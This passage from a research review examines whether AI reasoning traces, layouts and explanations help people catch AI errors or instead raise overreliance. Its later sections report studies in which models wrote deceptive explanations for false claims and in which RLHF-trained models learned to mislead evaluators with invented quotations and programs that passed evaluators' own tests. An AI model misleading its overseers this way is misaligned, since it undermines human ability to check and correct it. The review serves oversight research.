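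Schelhorn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reasoning steps make people more effective. They argue that the steps raised the fidelity ratings and that people who gave higher ratings got more tasks right, so the steps must have helped indirectly. But the researchers randomly assigned the steps, not the ratings. People who are good with data may both find the assistant clearer and solve more tasks, so ratings and scores could rise together even if neither affected the other. The direct comparison of scores with and without the steps is more reliable, and it found little difference.

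Participants had to click on a step to see its detailed output, so many may never have seen the part that could expose an error. Among those who had both the steps and the tables, clicking on the steps more often was not clearly related to the fidelity ratings.

### Where the experiments agree

The experiments measured different things, but nearly all suggest that people view the AI more favourably when they can see its reasoning. Participants accepted more of R1's answers, trusted the law-test chatbot more, agreed more often with the hiring AI and gave the data assistant higher ratings. The size of these effects varies, and the increase in acceptance that Palod and colleagues found could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain why the effects went in the same direction in four quite different tasks.

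It is much less clear whether seeing the reasoning also helps people judge better. Results from the engineering problems suggest that it does, those from the law-test summaries and the data assistant suggest that it barely helps, and those from the hiring task suggest that it can make people neglect what they know. Two of these tasks were poor tests of whether people can find errors by reading the reasoning, because the hiring AI's reasoning couldn't reveal the missing fact and the data assistant hid most of the detail.

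Traces may help most on the engineering problems, because readers with some schooling can check steps in a mathematical argument, and R1's traces include expressions of doubt and second attempts. A reader who can't follow the calculation might still notice that the model keeps revising its work. If this is how the traces helped, removing the doubts and second attempts could make the reasoning look better but less useful to readers.

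Other studies often lack a group that sees the AI's answers without its reasoning. Schröppel had 80 people check an AI's answers to school mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong, and people judged 62% to 68% correctly. Everyone saw the reasoning, so we don't know how they would have done without it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) included a direct answer among its six formats, but focused on how the formats compare.

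A larger version of the experiment by Palod and colleagues could settle much of this. It would need at least three times as many people and would need to directly compare showing the trace with showing the answer alone. Most importantly, it would need many more wrong answers, so that the result doesn't depend on how easy it was to spot R1's mistakes in two exam problems.

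## Does the layout of the reasoning change how many errors people catch?

Most of the experiments so far compared people who saw an AI's reasoning with people who didn't. In other experiments, everyone saw the reasoning and only its form varied. If people miss errors because a block of text is hard to follow, a better layout might help them catch more.

Take a school problem. A bathroom floor is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, the tiles are 6 inches on each side, and the question is how many square feet it covers. This solution contains a planted error, meaning one that somebody put there on purpose:

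1. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches.
2. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches.
3. In feet, the width is 60 ÷ 12 = 5.
4. In feet, the length is 120 ÷ 10 = 12.
5. The area is 5 × 12 = 60 square feet.

Here is the same solution as a graph:

```
10 tiles --(× 6)-->  60 in --(÷ 12)-->  5 ft --+

+--(×)--> 60 sq ft
20 tiles --(× 6)--> 120 in --(÷ 10)--> 12 ft --+
```

A foot has 12 inches, so the length is 10 feet and the area is 50 square feet. A reader of the list has to remember step 3 to notice that step 4 divides by a different number. In the graph, one conversion is directly above the other, so the mismatch is easy to see. But if the solution had divided by 10 both times, the graph would show no mismatch even though the answer would still be wrong.

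### Planted errors in school mathematics

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested four layouts on 125 undergraduates. They illustrate the layouts with the bathroom problem. Each student saw one layout and judged whether ten solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. Students who thought a solution was wrong also had to say which step contained the error.

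One layout was plain text. The other three were interactive: text with highlights, lines resembling a computer program, and a graph. All three placed the problem and a summary of its numbers beside the solution, gave each quantity its own colour, and had buttons for moving through the steps.

| Layout | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
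| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Program-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

People were significantly more accurate with each interactive layout than with plain text, both at judging solutions and at finding the faulty step. No two layouts differed significantly in how long people took. The paper reports the same overall test statistic for both accuracy measures and for time, which is almost certainly a copying mistake, but it reports separate figures for the comparisons between pairs of layouts.

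Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. A student who marked every solution as wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group. So the interactive layouts could have raised scores just by making people more suspicious.

Even with one correct solution in the mix, the graph group seems to have been better at finding planted errors. However students judged that solution, the plain-text group can't have caught more than about 82% of the errors, and the graph group must have caught at least 84%. The gap between the two groups was largest when students had to identify which of four to seven steps was faulty, and being suspicious in general wouldn't have helped them do that.

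The experiment can't show whether they also rejected more correct solutions. Each student judged only one correct solution, or about 31 per layout, and the paper reports those results only in a chart. Zhou and colleagues explain that a balanced test would have needed 18 solutions per person, which they worried would tire the students. Using five correct and five wrong solutions would have left out some of their nine types of error, but it would have been a much better test of judgement.

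It's also unclear how much the graph itself contributed. The three interactive layouts all had the summary and the colours, and the differences among them were not significant. Plain text with a good summary next to it might have done nearly as well.

### Six formats for the same problem

Lim and colleagues also planted errors, but found that plain steps worked best. Their 50 participants compared GPT-5 solutions in six formats: a direct answer, plain steps, a plan followed by its execution, a series of smaller subproblems, several separate solutions with a majority vote, and a general template filled in for the problem.

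A false alarm here means flagging a correct solution. The paper's rate for finding the faulty step covers only cases in which people picked a step, so the table also gives the rate across all planted errors.

| Format | Found, when people picked a step | Found, of all planted errors | False alarms | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% (21 of 22) | 88% (21 of 24) | 7.7% (2 of 26) | 11 |
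| Subproblems | 90.5% (19 of 21) | 73% (19 of 26) | 20.8% (5 of 24) | 11 |
| Several solutions | 73.2% (30 of 41) | 65% (30 of 46) | 12.5% (13 of 104) | 0 |
| Direct answer | 60.0% (15 of 25) | 58% (15 of 26) | 12.5% (3 of 24) | 3 |
| Plan, then execution | 57.1% (12 of 21) | 50% (12 of 24) | 19.2% (5 of 26) | 13 |
| Template | 52.2% (12 of 23) | 44% (12 of 27) | 17.4% (4 of 23) | 7 |

If the answers were independent, chance would rarely produce such a large gap between plain steps and plans in how many errors people caught. The gap in false alarms is only three answers, which chance could easily produce.

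Even the larger gap depends on few problems. For both plain steps and plans, the planted errors came from just six, so one unusually well-hidden error could move a format's score by about 17 percentage points. Lim and colleagues also acknowledge that the formats differed in length, wording and detail, because each came from a different prompt.

Every participant saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, so they could spot an error by comparing versions. This may be why they noticed that something was wrong 92% to 96% of the time in every format, including the direct answer (25 of 26 people). An overseer normally gets only one solution and can't make that comparison.

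The direct-answer results provide little evidence on whether reasoning helps at all, because people who judged a direct answer had often just read full solutions to the same problem. The researchers also note that their method is a poor fit for direct answers, since an error has to be planted in a step. Participants identified a faulty step in 15 direct answers, so at least some of those answers must have contained steps.

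Even people who found the faulty step often failed to identify what was wrong with it. Of the 21 who found it in plain steps, ten chose the right description of the error from a list. None of the 12 who found it in the format with plans did. Readers may see that a plan and its execution don't match without being able to tell which is wrong. That would explain why people noticed errors in this format but often blamed the wrong step.

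### Errors that the models made themselves

Planted errors give researchers control, but overseers have to catch the errors that models actually make. Schröppel's experiment with 80 people, mentioned earlier, used real model errors. Each person received four school problems that Meta's Llama 3.3 had solved, two correctly and two incorrectly. One group read ordinary step-by-step text. The other saw structured steps, each labelled with its goal, premises and partial result, and could click on a step to see which earlier ones it relied on.

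People found the structured steps easier to use than ordinary text (6.09 against 5.69 on a seven-point scale) and more useful (5.83 against 5.43). The group with structured steps judged 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% in the group with ordinary text. That difference wasn't significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −17 to +5 percentage points, so a large benefit from the structure is unlikely.

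The structured steps look worse when the comparison includes people who caught no mistakes. Schröppel measured how often people got the model to correct a mistake, which was possible only for those who had caught one. In the structured group, 13 of 37 people had done so, compared with 24 of 43 who read ordinary text. The rest accepted both of their wrong answers, which was 65% of the structured group and 44% of the ordinary-text group. If the layout made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in 15.

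Overreliance was therefore high in the structured group, which accepted at least 65% of the wrong answers and, judging by its overall accuracy, no more than about 76%. The same calculation gives between 44% and 64% for the group that read ordinary text. Some of this difference may come from how easy the mistakes were to spot, because the model wrote a separate solution for each format.

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) avoided that problem by giving both groups the same text. Language models answered arithmetic and reading comprehension questions and marked the facts in each answer that came from the question. Some of the 63 students saw these marks as coloured highlights, and the rest saw the text without them. Half of the answers were wrong, and students had at most two minutes for each.

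| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 27.8% | 45.2% |
| Seconds per answer | 62.4 | 47.3 |
| d' (calculated) | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| c (calculated) | −0.11 | −0.45 |

With highlights, students worked about a quarter faster and missed many more errors. If the groups were the same size, the rise in wrong answers accepted is about 2.6 standard errors. Students also accepted slightly more right answers, but that rise could be chance. Highlights mostly made students more willing to accept answers and, if anything, made it slightly harder for them to tell right answers from wrong ones.

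Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still raise accuracy in practice, since models are usually right. Their figures support this if more than about 75% of the model's answers are right, though students would miss more errors even then.

People also missed errors after a redesign in a more realistic task. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking an AI agent that looks things up on the web. They first tested three summaries of the agent's work with 12 people. People caught 9 of 23 wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 12 with a text that had clickable evidence, and 15 with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so these results are only weak evidence about which works best. People who missed errors often said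 the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

The researchers then built the checklist into the agent's full log and tested it against the plain log with 12 new people. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new design and 35 with the old one. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each design, so the new one didn't help them catch more errors. They took less time to catch an error with the new design (230 seconds instead of 271), but when they missed one, they were more confident that the answer was right (4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6).

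### Why the results conflict

The source of the errors probably explains much of the conflict. When a researcher changes one step of a correct solution, the rest usually stays correct, so readers can compare the faulty step with it. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a student could check each number against the summary. If the summary said 20 tiles and a step used 10, the layout would help the student notice the error.

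If a model misreads the question and also writes the summary of its solution, it may repeat the misreading in both, so that they agree with each other but are wrong. The web agent's checklist was deliberately designed to repeat the agent's mistakes in this way. When the agent wrongly logged a requirement as met, the researchers showed it as met, with a green tick. Colours and ticks then draw attention to the parts of the answer that are consistent with each other rather than to the error.

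Natural errors in these experiments may also have been harder to find. Llama solved about 95% of the school problems in Schröppel's set, so the ones it got wrong are probably among the trickiest. That would help explain why people did worse on them than students did on similar problems with planted errors. No experiment here used the same layouts for both kinds of error, which would test this explanation.

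Length matters too. Schröppel's structured answers were about three times as long as the ordinary ones, because every step repeated the context needed to check it. Zhou and colleagues rearranged the same reasoning without making it much longer. If extra text makes checking harder, labels help overall only when they save more effort than they add.

But less reading isn't always better. The checklist that helped people catch the most wrong answers in the first test of the web agent was also the slowest to use, at about nine minutes per wrong answer, and its users went back to the agent's full log most often. The students who saw highlights saved 15 seconds per answer but caught fewer errors. A layout can save time by helping people find errors faster, or by making them feel they have looked enough.

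Interactive layouts had both good and bad results. The graph had buttons, but so did Schröppel's steps, and the web agent's log had links throughout. How people can use the buttons may matter more. The graph let them move through every calculation in order, while a flowchart of an agent's actions could leave out the detail that was wrong. Both are diagrams of boxes and arrows, but the graph did best in its experiment and the flowchart did worst in its own.

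### Preferred layouts and missed errors

It costs companies much less to find out which layout users like than which one helps them catch errors. But these can be different layouts. In Schröppel's experiment, people rated the structured steps higher and apparently caught fewer mistakes with them.

People's preferences diverged from their performance less sharply than Lim and colleagues argue. They point out that the most popular format, the plan, was among the worst for finding errors. But the plan got 13 votes and plain steps got 11, which is practically a tie. Plain steps also got the most votes for making errors easy to detect and the highest ratings for being easy to understand.

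Elsewhere, people's ratings matched their performance. Students rated the graph highest for understanding solutions and spotting errors, and did best with it. People checking the web agent liked the flowchart least of the three summaries and caught the fewest errors with it. So people may catch more errors or fewer with a layout they rate highly.

One reason is that people who miss an error usually don't know they missed it, so they can't lower their ratings of the text's clarity or their own confidence to account for it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the study of people supervising agents, participants were about equally confident on every task, even though they found the defects much more often on some tasks than on others.

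*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* provides only limited evidence about oversight. Its 100 participants read five answers to questions about a short list of facts, such as who held a job at a given time. Each group of 25 saw one type of reasoning: DeepSeek R1's raw traces, summaries of those traces, explanations based on them, or short verified steps that a program had assembled from the relevant facts.

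People rated how well they could follow every step without confusion at 3.5 out of 5 for raw traces, 4.3 for explanations, 4.5 for summaries and 4.8 for verified steps. Frustration was 4.6 for raw traces and between 2.0 and 2.4 for the other formats. These differences are big enough that a company would have good reason not to show raw traces to customers who just want an answer.

But nobody in that study had to find an error. The summaries and explanations came only from traces that had reached the right answer, so the ratings don't show how clear a summary of a wrong trace would seem. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, raw traces also got the lowest ratings, but people judged answers at least as accurately with them as with any other form of reasoning.

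### Beyond school problems

Zhou and colleagues used problems that undergraduates can solve. Participants spent about a minute on each solution, which may have been enough time to work out the answer themselves and look for the step where the AI's version differed. The researchers compare their participants to code reviewers, who check work they didn't write. The comparison is fair for reviewers who could have written the code, but overseers often can't do the task alone.

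The solutions were also short, with four to seven steps, and those used by Lim and colleagues averaged fewer than four. A reader can keep that many steps in mind with almost any layout. Layout might matter much more for a reasoning trace, which can run to thousands of words, but a graph with 300 boxes could be as tiring to read as the text it replaces.

Planted errors in short solutions also differ from many real errors in having a definite location. In an earlier round of tests, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people use the web agent to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and used an estimate instead. This happened six times, and only three people noticed. In a graph of that calculation, the estimate would look like any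 other number, and all the arithmetic after it could be correct.

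## When do explanations lead people to accept wrong answers?

A poor layout can hide an error. An explanation can also make a wrong answer more believable, so that people catch fewer errors than they would if they saw only the answer.

Researchers saw signs of this before chatbots could write fluent reasons. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), online workers judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, and answered questions from the American law school entrance test. An AI recommended an answer and gave its confidence. It was right 84% of the time on the reviews and 65% on the law-test questions, close to people's accuracy without it. Some participants also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the review that supported the recommendation or a short written argument for the law-test answer.

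People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people working alone. Those who also saw the highlights scored 88%. Explanations made no clear difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks.

The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law test, people who saw an explanation of the recommendation did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. A review has only two possible labels, so for the reviews this means that they agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Participants learned after every item whether they had been correct, which should have made them more careful.

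A later review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), also found no overall benefit from explanations. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. Explanations had no significant effect on either comparison.

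The same researchers' update on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), looks more favourable. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People gained more from working with AI when it gave explanations (p = 0.002). This is consistent with the earlier experiments, because accepting more answers can raise people's scores when the AI is usually right, as in the earlier example with 1,000 answers. The analysis is also exploratory and compares experiments that differ in many other ways.

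### Explanations and sources from a chatbot

Kim and colleagues (2025) report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. A made-up chatbot called Theta answered half of the eight questions correctly. Its answers came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

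The explanations were post-hoc. The researchers gave ChatGPT an answer, right or wrong, and asked it why that answer was correct. The last two columns of numbers show the results when people also got links.

| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| d' (calculated) | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
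| c (calculated) | −0.61 | −0.86 | −0.55 | −0.79 |
| Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up when Theta was wrong | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |

The negative d' values mean that wrong answers looked more convincing than right ones, as you'd expect for questions that most people get wrong.

Explanations raised acceptance by about nine percentage points for right answers and about seven for wrong ones, averaged over the versions with and without links. If the judgements were independent, the rise for wrong answers is about 2.8 standard errors, so it is probably real. People's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hardly changed, so the result is close to the pure shift in acceptance bias described at the start.

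People rated explanations for wrong and right answers almost the same on how well they justified the answer (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7). Explanations also more than halved the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question. That worries me more than the ratings do, because people would often find the error by asking one.

Links lowered acceptance of wrong answers by ten points when there was no explanation and by six points when there was one, even though people opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The people who opened a link may have been more careful to begin with, but most of them still ended up with Theta's wrong answer.

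Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil began with "yes" but then put Brazil's population at 213 million and South America's at 430 million, which means about half the continent's people live in Brazil. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers that came with a self-contradictory explanation, only slightly less than the 73% they accepted with no explanation. They accepted 83% when the explanation was consistent. Because only three questions had self-contradictory explanations, the result may depend on their topics.

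### Length and confident wording

Longer explanations may make people more likely to accept wrong answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was right. The researchers measured confidence, so their results don't show how many wrong answers people would have accepted.

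In one set of experiments, 179 people saw answers in three lengths. The shortest gave only the answer and the model's confidence level, in about nine words. The short explanations typically had 24 to 34 words, and the long ones 64 to 115. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer.

To measure how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. It was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word versions. The extra text made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

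The wording also affected participants' ratings. In one question, two carts collided and stuck together, and the model correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. Some participants read that the model was "sure" of this, others that it was "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and ratings rose with each step in certainty. But the researchers had told the model which phrase to use, so the phrase didn't indicate whether the answer was right. Participants couldn't know that, and in ordinary conversation it is sensible to take "I'm not sure" seriously.

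*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a confident tone also makes people miss errors in the reasoning. Each of 800 people saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, and an AI's step-by-step argument that the behaviour was or wasn't acceptable. The researchers left some arguments intact and altered others by removing an important step, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail. They also varied the tone with words like "might" or "definitely".

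| Argument | People who said it contained an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

People reported an error 50% of the time when the tone was hedged, 47% when it was neutral and 41% when it was confident. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But these figures seem to include the intact arguments, where reporting an error is a false alarm. They average 46%, which is close to the average for all four rows of the table (48%) and well below the average for the three flawed kinds (58%). A confident tone may therefore have made people less willing to object to anything, which would also have reduced false alarms. The drop was largest for missing steps, though, which suggests that the confident tone did make people miss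 some real errors.

Tone had no clear effect on how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. The main analysis averages results across verdicts that matched the benchmark's moral label and those that didn't, so it doesn't show whether a confident tone led people to accept wrong verdicts.

Missing steps may be the bigger practical problem. They were the hardest errors to notice, and Park and colleagues found them in roughly 56% to 68% of the reasoning they checked from six current models on similar scenarios. Another model did most of that checking, and what counts as a missing step is partly subjective. Readers may have noticed some gaps but thought the missing steps too obvious to write down.

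### Fluency, and having reasons at all

People may also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation. One said that the lack of an explanation made the answer "too hard to trust". Responses to the self-contradictory explanations also suggest this, since people who had followed the argument about Brazil should have rejected the answer.

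None of this is a direct test, which would compare no explanation with an empty one, such as "this is the answer because it is correct". If the empty explanation raised acceptance, the content couldn't be the cause. The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues came close with its nine-word answers, but every version included a statement of confidence.

The evidence that fluency causes overreliance is also mostly indirect. Fluent text takes little effort to read, so it may feel true, but none of these experiments varied how smoothly an explanation read while keeping its content the same. The law-test experiment by Cohen and colleagues, which found that explanations helped people catch errors, is also a clear counterexample. One group saw explanations from Bansal and colleagues' study instead of ChatGPT-5's. They accepted 68% of the right answers and corrected 36% of the wrong ones, both well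 below the figures for ChatGPT-5's explanations. If fluency alone caused overreliance, you wouldn't expect people to do better on both counts with text from a language model.

My best guess is that, as Fok and Weld argue, whether an explanation leads people to accept a wrong answer depends on whether they can use it to check the answer. A reader given an explanation of how many people live in Brazil has to trust the figures and then do a division, which many people apparently skipped.

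### Reasons for false claims

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, studied explanations that a model wrote to support a falsehood. Their 1,192 participants rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). They then saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could change their rating. Some saw only the verdict ("This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE"), while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3.

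A wrong verdict without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Most of the effect therefore came from the wrong verdict, and the reasons increased it by roughly 40% to 45%. Although these are ratings of belief, they are broken down by whether the headline was true and whether the verdict was honest.

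The title's claim, that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones, has weaker support. The researchers compared how far people moved their ratings in either direction. Someone who already believes a true headline can raise their rating only a little when the AI confirms it, but can lower it a lot when the AI denies it. Deceptive explanations would then move people further even if they were no better as arguments. The researchers suggest novelty and emotional content as causes, but this simpler explanation could be enough. They also hadn't planned the comparison in advance.

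At least one trivia item also looks mislabelled. The paper gives "The black box in a plane is black" as an example of a true statement, and the reply that these boxes are bright orange as an example of a deceptive explanation. Flight recorders are in fact bright orange. This doesn't undermine the main results, which come from the headlines, but it makes me less sure of the fact-checking.

When a deceptive reason wouldn't have supported the verdict even if it were true, belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower than when it would have, which is about as much as adding a reason had raised belief. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking weren't clearly less affected by deceptive verdicts, with or without reasons. Those who said they knew more about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline when it came with a deceptive reason. But self-rated knowledge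 is a poor measure of actual knowledge, so I wouldn't conclude that experts are easier to fool.

### Training on human approval

In these experiments, researchers asked for the misleading text or edited it themselves. Training might also make a model misleading by accident. Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people will like, and the first model learns to write answers that score well. If raters can't always tell when an answer is wrong, a convincing wrong answer can score as well as a right one.

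*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. This task used two reward models, one trained for the task and one on general preferences from a public chatbot site. In the second, a model wrote short programs, and ten students had ten minutes to check each one and could run their own tests.

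| | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All judgements that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models themselves barely improved at either task. Wen and colleagues don't give the share of right answers that people accepted, but the last column suggests that people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in the reading task. About half of the answers in that task were right. If people had only become more willing to accept answers, the extra right answers they accepted would have roughly offset the extra wrong ones, but their overall error rate rose.

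The evaluators worked at least as hard after the model was trained, using the full three minutes both times and writing slightly more tests for its programs. But the outputs had changed. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and used invented quotations or statistics that sounded plausible. One program from the trained model passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program, but it passed every test the student evaluating it thought of.

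*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* became a standard example of training that teaches a model to mislead, but the training had serious flaws. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examined the code and found that in the reading task the reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could only reward arguments for sounding good. The model being trained was given only the first 482 tokens of passages that averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o, which the critics used as a check, judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question, in which case the model could only learn to sound right.

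Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model with the cut passages, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward went up. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation.

Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters can't check long documents either. This is a fair defence of the reward model, since many raters do judge answers without looking anything up, but it's a weak reason to cut the passages for the model that has to answer, which no developer would do on purpose.

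The critique doesn't change the finding that people accepted many more wrong answers after the training. This is good evidence that people struggle with arguments from a model that learned to please a judge who can't check the facts. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary training has this effect, or that the effect is close to 24 percentage points. The programming result is more reliable, but the training there also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

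*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern, though its human participants did not check for errors. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements.

### Persuasion and hidden errors

Current models can persuade people of false claims when instructed to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory. They conclude that people aren't inherently more resistant to an AI that misleads them than to one that informs them, although arguments against the theories produced more of the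 large changes in belief.

Persuading someone in a debate is a different skill from hiding an error. Someone debating a chatbot knows that it is arguing for a position, and the result is a change of opinion. An overseer has to find any wrong step in a solution, and such errors are usually unintentional. A model could be very persuasive in a debate and still make mistakes that an overseer would easily spot. But if a model had a reason to get a particular answer approved, it could use its persuasive skill on the overseer.

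Two of the results are encouraging. A later correction reversed the effect of the arguments for conspiracy theories, though a correction helps an overseer only if somebody finds the error and tells her. Instructing the model to use only accurate information also made it much less effective at promoting the theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Neither safeguard does much about unintentional errors, since a model that has learned a wrong figure will present it as accurate.

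### Changing when and how people consult the AI

The best-known remedy for overreliance is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Park and colleagues cite 2021 work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which reports that "cognitive forcing functions" of this kind can reduce it. The idea is that people who have already thought about the problem can compare the AI's answer with their own.

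Deciding before seeing the AI's answer doesn't make people immune to overreliance. Everyone in the experiment by Danry and colleagues rated each headline before seeing the AI's verdict, and deceptive reasons still changed their minds. In the hiring experiment described earlier, people also decided first and still agreed with the AI more when they saw its reasoning. Neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's answer before deciding, so overreliance might have been even worse if people hadn't decided first.

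The remedy also has a drawback, because people may stick with a wrong answer of their own. When Cohen and colleagues had people solve visual puzzles alone before seeing the AI's choice, participants knew that the AI was right about 76% of the time, but their final accuracy was still far lower. Most of their first answers were wrong, yet each extra point of confidence in an answer, on a five-point scale, went with 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting recommendation.

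Asking the chatbot more questions is easier but seems to do little to change people's answers. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people each answered three questions with ChatGPT's help, then tried again using suggested follow-up questions, such as asking ChatGPT why it might be wrong. They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. They became more confident in 19 cases and less confident in eight.

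Looking at sources worked better in the same study. One question asked how many grains of rice end up on the last square of a Go board if you start with one grain and double it on each square. ChatGPT got the board size wrong. One participant first accepted its answer, then checked the sources and corrected it. In the larger experiment, people spent 1.39 minutes on a wrong answer when they had links and 0.89 minutes when they didn't, so the extra checking took about 30 seconds each time.

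Another option is to tell people how likely the answer is to be right. This information is often available inside the model but left out of its explanation. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' internal confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78 at telling right answers from wrong ones, on the scale where 0.5 is guessing. People who read the models' normal explanations scored about 0.6. Under the assumptions used earlier, these scores correspond to a d' of roughly 1 for the models and 0.3 for the readers.

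Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, so that "I'm not sure" appeared when its confidence was low. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, this was a simulation based on existing data, and people's own answers didn't improve, because they could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know the right one.

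Cohen and colleagues compared showing people the AI's probability for each option with showing them a written explanation, and the results were mixed. On the visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected 38% of the AI's errors, while those who read explanations corrected 16%. On the law-test questions, people corrected 35% with probabilities and 48% with explanations. The groups were small, and the two puzzle groups saw answers from different AI models, so the 38% and 16% may not be a fair comparison.

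A system can also use its confidence to decide which answers a person should look at. Bansal and colleagues split their 50 reviews for each task at the AI's median confidence, and seven of the AI's eight errors were in the less confident half. They showed people reasons for both labels in that half and for only one label in the rest. People then agreed with the AI less often in the less confident half, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve.

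Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the system had settled the clear cases by itself and left the rest to the participants. On the visual puzzles, accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. They based this estimate on answers they had already collected, so the real gain could be smaller. But participants would have corrected fewer of the AI's errors, 31% instead of 38%, because they would not have seen the answers the AI was confidently wrong about, such as the eighth error in Bansal and colleagues' study.

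## Do experts gain from seeing an AI's reasoning?

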